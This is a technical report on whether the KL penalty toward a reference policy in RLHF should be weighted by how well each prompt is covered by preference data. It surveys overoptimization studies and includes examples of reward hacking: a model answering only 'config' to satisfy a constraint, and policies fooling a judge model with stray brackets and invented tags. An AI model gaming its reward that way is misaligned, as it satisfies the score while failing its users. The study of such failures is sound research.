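# Data-coverage-weighted anchoring to a reference policy in language model fine-tuning

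## Background: reward models and the penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers often fine-tune a language model on human feedback. Training raises the probability of responses that people prefer, while a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen earlier copy. The penalty nearly always has the same weight on every prompt. Should it instead be heavier on prompts where the reward is based on few human judgments, and lighter where it is based on many?

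The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF papers treat the language model as a policy π, which assigns a probability to each possible response y given a context x. The context is a prompt, or a prompt plus the tokens (word fragments) written so far. The frozen copy is the reference policy, π_ref. It is usually a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate good answers written by people.

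### From comparisons to a reward

People find it hard to give consistent numerical scores to text, so in RLHF they compare responses instead. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labelers pick the best of four responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. One ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

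A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It is itself a language model, altered so that it returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, labelers are expected to split evenly between them. When the scores differ by 1, about 73% of labelers are expected to prefer the higher-scoring response, and when they differ by 3, about 95% are. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the preferred response in each comparison and y_l is the other one.

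This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score on one prompt and subtracting 2 from every score on another leaves it unchanged. The data therefore fix the reward only up to an arbitrary amount f(x) for each prompt, so a score of 3 on a tax question and 1 on a poem don't show which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues had to pick a zero point by hand, and shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. The ambiguity is harmless for training, because Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two rewards differing only by f(x) lead to the same optimal policy and the same predicted preferences. β, introduced next, sets how far the policy moves for a given gap between the scores of responses to one prompt.

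### The objective and its solution

The policy trains on this objective:

maximize over π: E_x [ E_(y∼π) [r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and large when the policy often produces responses that the reference policy almost never would. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The coefficient β is the anchor strength.

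Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic, which labelers had not been asked to judge. It also keeps the policy inside the range where the reward model is valid. This last reason raises the question of whether β should vary by prompt, since that range may be wider on some prompts than on others.

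The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, derives in a few lines. Take a single prompt. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

E_(y∼π) [ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref(y|x). The product π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) doesn't sum to 1 over all responses, so divide it by its sum, Z(x). The expression is now the KL divergence from π to this rescaled distribution, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

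π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reward model scores one of them higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the odds in favor of the better response go up by a factor of e^(1/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.4, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88. With β = 1 it would rise to 0.73, which is just the share of labelers expected to prefer it. With β = 0.1 the policy would give the other response less than one time in ten thousand. So a β below 1 turns a moderate majority among labelers into a near-certainty in the model, at least if the scores keep their Bradley-Terry scale. (Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a variance of 1, and a given β then means something different.)

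The result also depends on the response's probability under the reference policy. If the better response had started at 1%, the same gap and β = 0.5 would raise it only to about 7%. A response that has zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever its score.

In practice, training only approximates this solution. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for one small model with a known reward. Their policy was still well short of it after two million training samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

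### The penalty, token by token

There are far too many possible responses to sum over when computing the divergence, so training programs estimate it from samples. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the logarithm of π/π_ref for a response is a sum of one term per token. The program samples a response from the policy, computes the log-probability of each token under both models, and subtracts the reference model's values from the policy's.

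A common method, described in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), adds the reward model's score only at the last token and subtracts a penalty of β·(log π − log π_ref) at every token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference policy gives it 0.3, the log-ratio is 0.69, and at β = 0.05 the penalty is about 0.035. When the policy gives a token less probability than the reference policy does, the penalty becomes a small bonus. Averaged over many of the policy's own samples, the total penalty can't be negative.

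The penalty's effect depends on where the program puts it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares several options. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as above, gives a gradient that is correct on average when the policy trains on its own fresh samples. Adding the same log-ratio to the loss and differentiating it gives a gradient that averages to zero, so it adds noise without anchoring the policy. The popular algorithm GRPO puts a different estimator in the loss. Its gradient is biased, although training with it was stable in the paper's experiments. The β set in a configuration file therefore does not always have the effect that β has in the formula.

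### One multiplier for an average

β can also be read as the price attached to a limit. Suppose a developer wants the highest reward for which the divergence, averaged over prompts, stays below some ε. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with a penalty: subtract β times the excess of the average divergence over ε, and choose β so that the limit just holds. As ε is a constant it drops out of the optimization, and what remains is the RLHF objective. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) runs the argument in the other direction, minimizing divergence subject to a floor on expected reward, and arrives at the same form of solution with a multiplier of 1/β.

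There is one limit here, on one average, and hence one multiplier. A separate limit for each prompt would need a separate multiplier for each, β(x). With a single β the divergence on any particular prompt lands wherever the reward gap puts it. Here are three prompts, each with two responses that start at 50/50, all at β = 0.5:

| Reward gap | Probability of the better response | Divergence on this prompt (nats) |
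|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.68 |

The average is 0.34 nats, so the policy would exactly meet an average limit of 0.34, even though it moves twice that far on the third prompt and barely at all on the first. This is fine if the gap of 3 rests on thousands of comparisons of similar responses, but the policy moves just as far if the reward model is extrapolating from a handful.

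Reinforcement learning researchers had already used an average in a related problem. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) wanted to limit how far each training step moves a policy from the previous one, rather than from a fixed reference. In their theory, the limit applied in every state. They judged that this created too many constraints to be practical, so they limited the average instead, which did about as well in their experiments. This is some evidence that averaging can work with little loss in performance. But their tasks were simulated robots and Atari games, where the environment supplies the true reward, so the reward is equally trustworthy in every state. A later method, in *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization* (2023), raises β when the largest divergence in a batch of data exceeds the limit and lowers it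 when that divergence is comfortably below the limit. It still uses one β for all states, adjusted according to the state with the largest divergence.

### Adaptive and fixed anchor strengths

Developers have long known that a good β is hard to pick. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the PPO algorithm used in early RLHF, noted that one value may not work throughout training, even on a single problem. One variant in the paper halved β when an update's divergence fell well below a target and doubled it when the divergence rose well above the target.

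Ziegler and colleagues brought a gentler version to language models in 2019. They had found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences from the reference policy, which made the runs hard to compare. So for some experiments they fixed the divergence and let β move:

e = (observed KL − target KL) / target KL, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

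For cheerful story continuation, the target divergence from the reference model was 10 nats over 24 tokens. If the measured divergence was 15 nats, the relative error of 0.5 was clipped to 0.2, and β rose by 2%. Over many steps, these small changes bring the policy back to its target. The summarization tasks used a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

This controller adapts β only over training time. It takes one observed divergence and outputs one β for the next step. A later implementation, PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, takes a starting coefficient, a target and a setting for how fast to react, none of which depends on the prompt. Two prompts in the same batch always get the same anchor strength, even if the evidence behind their rewards is very different.

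Practitioners have since returned to fixed KL coefficients. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, which includes material from 2026, Lambert says the norm is now a small constant, such as the 0.05 in the open-source training code open-instruct. Many recipes for training reasoning models and tool-using agents have no KL term. Those recipes mostly take their reward from a program that checks the answer, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

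Checkable rewards don't entirely remove the problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports training on instructions whose constraints a program can verify, with fixed values of β from 0 to 0.05. At low values, the general quality of the responses fell. At the highest value, quality matched the original model's, but the score for satisfying constraints rose only from 22.2 to 23.0. A method that changed the reward instead reached 28.8 with no loss of quality, so the strong uniform penalty had prevented achievable gains.

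*Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a fixed β of 0.05, but runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models did better with 0.0325, while runs with smaller reward models did not benefit from the lower value. If the larger reward models were also more reliable, this resembles an evidence-dependent β, with a weaker penalty where the reward is more reliable. However, β was set once for a whole run, whereas an evidence-weighted penalty would vary by prompt.

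### Coverage

That choice depends on how much evidence there is, which is usually described in terms of coverage, or how well the reward model's training data represent the prompts the policy will receive and the responses it will produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a strict definition. Let μ(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the process that generated the comparison data. The data cover a policy π if the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) stays below some constant C for every response and every prompt that can occur. If the policy gives an answer 20% of the time and the data source gave it 10% of the time, the ratio is 2, and labelers have probably judged many answers like it. If the data source gave that answer only once in a million times, the ratio is 200,000, and the reward model's score for it is extrapolated from other cases.

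The data often come from the reference policy itself, and the KL penalty then directly limits how far the policy can move outside the data's coverage, though only loosely. Song and colleagues calculate that under an average divergence of ε, the ratio of a response's probability under the policy, π(y|x), to its probability under the reference can be as large as exp(ε/π(y|x)). If the policy gives a response one time in a hundred, a divergence of just 0.1 nats allows a ratio of about 22,000.

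Prompts, like responses, vary in how well the training data covers them. Of the customer prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and 1.9% asked the model to extract information from a text. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English. The data therefore covers a request for a short story about a bear at the beach much better than a request in Hungarian to find the notice period in a rental contract. If task and language were independent, only about 25 of the 33,000 prompts in the reward dataset would have been extraction tasks in a language other than English. The reward model returns a score for both requests, but the score doesn't indicate how much data supports it.

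A reward model can be right even where its training data is sparse. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though these were rare in its fine-tuning data, so at least some of what it had learned from English carried over.

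## How policies behave under a uniform penalty

A policy optimized far enough against an imperfect score should eventually get worse by any better measure of quality. Finding that point requires judging the policy's responses repeatedly as it moves away from the reference, which is too expensive to do with people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. A smaller model's score is the proxy reward. They then optimized against the proxy and recorded both scores.

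They optimized with both reinforcement learning, using PPO, and best-of-n sampling. They set β to zero in all but one set of PPO runs. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Its divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 1,000 responses is about 6 nats away.

Under both methods the gold reward rose, flattened out and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold reward with two formulas:

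best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

This report uses a and b for the paper's α and β because β already stands for the anchor strength. The best-of-n formula was chosen from data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

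The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a/b is 3, the peak is at d = 7.4, or a divergence of 55 nats. The curve returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times the value at the peak. Because divergence is d², a policy has lost everything it gained when its divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak.

As reward models grew larger, b shrank smoothly while a hardly changed. Since b sits inside an exponent, a small decrease in it moves the peak substantially. In the example above, a 10% decrease moves the peak from 55 nats to about 106. Policy size made much less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

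More data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though a and b didn't follow a clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons didn't help. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Any measure of the evidence behind a reward should probably count distinct comparisons.

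If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, optimizing the proxy would never lower the expected gold reward. The expected gain in gold reward would be a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy reward, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), which is half when the two variances are equal. Heavy-tailed noise can behave differently. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in gold reward, which might have been expected to level off instead, to extrapolation. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better within that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. An evidence-weighted penalty is supposed to limit errors of this kind, which come from gaps in the data's coverage.

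### Is the penalty just early stopping?

In the remaining runs, Gao and colleagues applied the KL penalty at several values of β, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger β made the policy settle closer to its starting point. But at any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without changing the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They likened the penalty's effect to stopping training early, and warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

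Readers questioned this equivalence in the forum discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. One asked whether it had been quantified, since it is hard to judge from two separate plots. Another pointed out that the two procedures can't be producing the same policies, since their proxy rewards differ, even though the gold reward model scores those policies equally. This reader also expected the equivalence to fail for a very good reward model, because if the proxy is nearly the gold reward, a penalty that yields more proxy reward per nat must also yield more gold reward. Runs with a strong penalty take many more steps to reach the same divergence, and the guess offered in reply was that the extra steps may go into exploiting the reward model, which would matter less with a better one.

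Even if a uniform penalty is only a form of early stopping, a penalty that varies by prompt, β(x), could in effect stop training early on some prompts and late on others. No choice of checkpoint can do that, because early stopping applies to the whole model. A developer who stops at step 500 stops for every prompt, including those on which the policy could safely have kept improving. Gao and colleagues' negative result is about a single β, so it leaves open whether a varying one would help.

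### How far a dataset of a given size lets a policy go

Gao and colleagues had no law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They asked how large a divergence budget K a developer should allow when the reward model was trained on M comparisons.

The theory uses a simplified setting with a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. The base policy chooses among the relevant responses independently of their rewards, so its average reward is the mean of the distribution. A trained policy is fitted to the M comparisons and may diverge from the base policy by K nats on average. Two separate limits apply to its gain.

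One bound on the gain comes from a standard inequality relating KL divergence to expected values. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + t·s²/2, and minimizing over t gives a bound of s·√(2K).

The other comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns the mean. The best a policy can do is pick the top response among the 2pM, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most s·√(2 log N) above the mean. Together, the two limits give

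gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to this ceiling. Their construction picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair among them. For large budgets and datasets, it comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling, even with noisy labels. The budget K should therefore grow like log(pM). With a smaller budget the policy misses achievable gains, and with a larger one it goes further than the data can support.

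If 1% of responses are relevant to a typical prompt, the formula gives these values:

| Comparisons (M) | Useful divergence, log(1 + 2pM), in nats | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3 s |
| 6,000 | 4.8 | 3.1 s |
| 60,000 | 7.1 | 3.8 s |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 s |

Once the dataset is reasonably large, ten times as much data raises the useful divergence by only about 2.3 nats. The ceiling is flat beyond the useful divergence, so in this model extra divergence neither helps nor hurts, provided the policy makes the best possible use of the data. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from reward models that use the data less well.

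To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the datasets covered between 2 and 1,000 prompts. For each of 128 other prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and selected the best of N by proxy reward. They then recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of N. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a fit in √M and 57.1% for a fit in M.

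The results were similar when best-of-N was replaced with the optimal policy formula, which reweights the sampled responses by exp(r/β). They also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels, although the fits were looser (about 95% to 96%). The square root is less certain, because a line in plain log M fitted nearly as well for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels. It's safer to conclude that returns to data are roughly logarithmic than to rely on the exact form.

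The published fits also cover only the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so the rule for setting K rests mainly on the theory. None of the experiments trained a policy. Every prompt in the training data had 300 comparisons, and the theory uses one value of p for all prompts. If the same logic held for individual prompts, a prompt with 10,000 relevant comparisons should be allowed about 4.6 nats more than one with 100. This extrapolation is suggestive, but the paper doesn't test it.

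### Direct alignment methods

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods such as DPO train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The reference policy and β are part of the loss. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC on summarizing Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

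Win rates followed the same hump, rising and then falling as β decreased and the divergence grew. Many runs with a weak anchor peaked after only a quarter of the first epoch. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, so the data are stronger evidence for the hump than for the formula's logarithmic term.

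Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratio between policy and reference on response length, and found that length explained more of the variation under a strong anchor, where the divergence budget was small. They suggest that a policy that must stay close to the reference learns simple features first. If so, raising β on prompts with little evidence won't necessarily make the policy's remaining changes there more trustworthy, because those changes could be smaller but mostly about length.

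### Raising β, and moving the reference

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* shows how blunt a uniform β can be in its experiments on checkable instructions. At the usual setting of β = 0.001, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its score for satisfying constraints, from 22.2 to 41.4. But the judged quality of its answers fell from 3.98 to 2.16 out of 10, and their average length from 485 tokens to 152. One prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, and the trained model satisfied the constraint by answering only "config". As the background section noted, the only β that restored the original quality also gave up nearly all of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

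CALIF, the alternative that did better, uses the reference policy to set a probability range for each prompt. Before training, the reference policy answers each request twice, once with the constraint and once without it. The ends of the range are the probabilities of these two answers under the reference policy, given the request alone. During training, a response that satisfies a constraint earns a small bonus if its probability falls inside the range, and any response above the range earns nothing. The upper limit matters because a version that rewarded high probability without it produced long, repetitive text with a quality of 1.91. With both limits, CALIF raised the constraint score and largely preserved quality even with β at zero.

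So a limit fitted to each prompt preserved gains that were lost under a uniform penalty. But this doesn't quite support an evidence-weighted penalty. The checking program is always right about whether a response satisfies the constraint, so more data wouldn't make it more accurate. Its flaw is that it checks nothing else about the answer. A rule that lowered β wherever the reward was certain would lower it here, and the answers would get worse.

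Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the penalty but replaced the reference with the current policy every 200 steps. They trained models on the Reddit summarization task with a gold reward model. In theory, resetting the reference this way should be the same as lowering β. The optimal policy after the first stage is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Each later stage uses the previous stage's policy as its reference and multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, so the policy after k stages is proportional to π_ref·exp(k·r/β). This is also the solution for a single run with an anchor strength of β/k, so five stages at β = 0.3 should produce the same policy as one run at β = 0.06.

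The proxy rewards ended up close together, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.2% with the best fixed β and 78.1% with resets. Two other models gained 8 and 16 points, and a fourth, already above 80%, gained nothing. Ackermann and colleagues also tested keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in the i-th stage, which should have the same optimum as resets at every stage. This beat a constant β but did worse than resets.

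Their explanation is that each reset gives the policy time to settle in a region where small changes to it barely affect the reward. In their measurements, the reward model was more accurate in such regions, and the new reference then keeps the policy close to one of them. However, resets need many more training steps. The penalty was also part of the loss instead of the reward. Shah and colleagues found that this can bias the penalty's gradient, so the runs may not have approached the optimum that the formula describes. On a second task, following general instructions with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, resets were slightly better than an ordinary penalty for the smallest model and somewhat worse for the two larger ones.

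A gentler way to move the reference is to anchor to two policies at once. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) weights the divergence from the initial policy by α and the divergence from the current policy by 1 − α. On a helpfulness task, its version of PPO won 88.4% of comparisons with the initial model, against 80.9% for standard PPO. If each update multiplies π_ref^α · π_current^(1−α) by exp(r/β), the policy converges to π_ref·exp(r/(αβ)), which is also the solution for a single anchor of strength αβ.

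Both results complicate any attempt to derive the right β(x) from the formula for the optimal policy. Runs with the same theoretical optimum produced models of different quality, so quality depends on the path training takes as well as on the anchor strength.

### Why training on checkable answers often drops the penalty

A program that compares a final answer with the known solution is as accurate for unusual responses as for typical ones. This removes the main reason for staying near the reference, but the penalty still slows learning. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on grade-school math problems. In some runs a program checked the answer, and in others a small language model graded it after being given the correct solution. The table shows the share of test problems solved. The last column is for their own method, which penalizes large gradients instead of using a reference policy.

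| Source of the reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to testing whether β should depend on how trustworthy the reward is. The task and the models stay the same, and only the source of the reward changes. When the reward came from the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. When it came from the judge, the penalty kept the larger model from collapsing, whereas training without a penalty had taught models to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented tags. A β suited to one reward would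 be wrong for the other. But the experiment compares two sources of reward, not prompts with more and less evidence, and Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these runs. The last column also shows that a stronger anchor isn't the only possible response to an unreliable reward.

Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained on checkable answers without the penalty. Lambert adds GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Kimi K3, whose recipe has no reference policy, both from 2026. The two sources conflict on the earlier Kimi K2. When Lambert and his co-workers trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

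A policy's divergence from the reference can stay limited even without a penalty. In one public run with β = 0, shown by Lambert, the divergence rose at first and then fluctuated over about a million episodes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples tends to reach solutions close to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reinforce responses that the policy already gives. The paper also found that the divergence on the new task determines how much the model forgets of its other abilities. The tendency to stay close therefore protects old skills, but it doesn't depend on whether the reward is correct.

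According to Lambert, work on regularization has moved from drift away from the reference to drift between the sampling policy and the training policy. Agents take many steps before they receive a reward, and the software that generates their responses can differ slightly from the policy being trained. In TMax, training became less stable when tasks ran past ten turns. Several recent methods therefore ignore tokens on which the two policies disagree too much. This limits how far the policy moves from its recent version, but not its total distance from the reference.

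### How the divergence is spread over prompts and tokens

After reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model's next-token distribution is almost unchanged at most positions in a response. A small subset of tokens accounts for most of the divergence and contributes disproportionately to the improvement in reasoning. A uniform β weights divergence equally at every position, so nearly all of the penalty comes from these few tokens. This is one motivation for penalties that vary by token.

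Much less is known about prompts. Gao and colleagues print one example in full, with best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Their proxy reward model had only 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
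| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold reward goes up, down and up again, and as they note, single questions don't follow the clean curve of the average. (The gold reward model also prefers the pothole to the sponge, which is the right answer.)

Some studies report results by type of prompt. In the experiments on checkable instructions, constraints on individual words were the hardest for the original models. Training raised the constraint score most on these prompts, but also lowered answer quality most. Ackermann and colleagues sorted competition math problems by how often the original model solved problems of that type. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of training without a penalty, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. The differences are small, but they show that a single training run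 can be past its peak accuracy on some prompts and still improving on others. However, these studies grouped prompts by difficulty and didn't report how much evidence supported the reward in each group.

The averages in the scaling studies can't reveal such differences either. For example, two equally large groups of prompts could both follow Gao and colleagues' formula with a = 1, but with b = 1/3 for the well-covered group and b = 1/2 for the poorly covered one. If training moves both groups equally far, their average follows the same formula with b = 5/12. The average gain peaks at 1.69, at a divergence of 16 nats. By then the poorly covered group has been getting worse since 7 nats, while the well-covered group would keep improving until 55. Stopping each group at its own peak would raise the average gain to 1.91, or 13% more. Whether real prompts differ this much is unknown, since nobody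 has published separate curves for prompts with plentiful and scarce comparisons.

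## What a limit on divergence guarantees when the reward is wrong

Theory is the best available guide to how anchoring should differ between well-covered and poorly covered prompts. Several theorems bound how much a policy can gain from errors in the reward, given how far it has moved from the reference policy.

Let e(x, y) be the reward model's score minus the true reward, shifted on each prompt so that it averages zero under the reference policy. This shift is harmless, for the reason given in the background section. A policy's average e on a prompt is its false gain, the part of its rise in score over the reference policy that isn't a rise in true reward.

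Suppose the errors on prompt x are sub-Gaussian with scale σ(x), meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ(x). (This σ has nothing to do with the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model.) Formally, for every t,

log E_(y∼π_ref) [exp(t · e(x, y))] ≤ t² · σ(x)² / 2

The derivation also needs a standard identity for the best achievable value of the RLHF objective, which appears in Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Write KL(x) for the divergence on prompt x. With an anchor strength of 1/t and any reward R,

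max over π: { E_(y∼π) [R(x, y)] − KL(x)/t } = (1/t) · log E_(y∼π_ref) [exp(t · R(x, y))]

Now put the error e in place of R. No policy can exceed the maximum, so for every policy

false gain on x ≤ KL(x)/t + t · σ(x)²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL(x))/σ(x), which gives

false gain on x ≤ σ(x) · √(2 · KL(x))

If a policy has moved 2 nats from the reference on each of two prompts, one with σ = 0.1 and one with σ = 1, the false gain is at most 0.2 on the first and 2 on the second. To limit the false gain on the second prompt to 0.2, the policy would have to stay within 0.02 nats of the reference there, a hundredth of the divergence.

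A uniform penalty charges the same price per nat on both prompts, and it may let the policy move further on the worse one. Suppose the true rewards and the errors are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and β = 0.5. The optimal policy then has these values:

| | Prompt with σ = 0.1 | Prompt with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence (nats) | 0.52 | 2.5 |
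| True gain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False gain | 0.02 | 2 |

The errors spread out the scores, so the policy moves almost five times as far on the second prompt. The extra divergence does not increase the true reward.

If the average divergence is at most ε, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality still limits the average false gain to at most √(2ε) times the root mean square of σ(x). For the two prompts and an average of 2 nats, this bound is 1.42, and a policy can come very close to it by putting nearly all of its 4 nats on the second prompt. If it put 3.98 nats on the first prompt and 0.02 on the second, the average false gain would be at most 0.24. A single average limit allows both allocations. This directly supports a penalty that varies by prompt, provided that σ(x) differs between prompts and developers can estimate it.

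### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound guarantees nothing if no finite σ(x) exists. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. It proves that for such a reward, a policy can have an average reward above any target while its divergence from the reference is arbitrarily small.

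The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t, raising the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, and scaling the others down slightly. The high-scoring responses score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average score. The divergence is at most roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

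For example, suppose the reward's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. An error above one million then occurs once in 10¹⁸ responses. A policy that produces such errors once in 10,000 responses, and otherwise responds as the reference policy does, raises its average score by about 150 while diverging from the reference by only 0.003 nats. Its true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

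Light tails rule this out because they cap the average reward at any given divergence, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues show that lowering β toward zero raises true quality without limit. The table above gives a small example, in which the errors on the second prompt wasted divergence but did not reduce the true gain.

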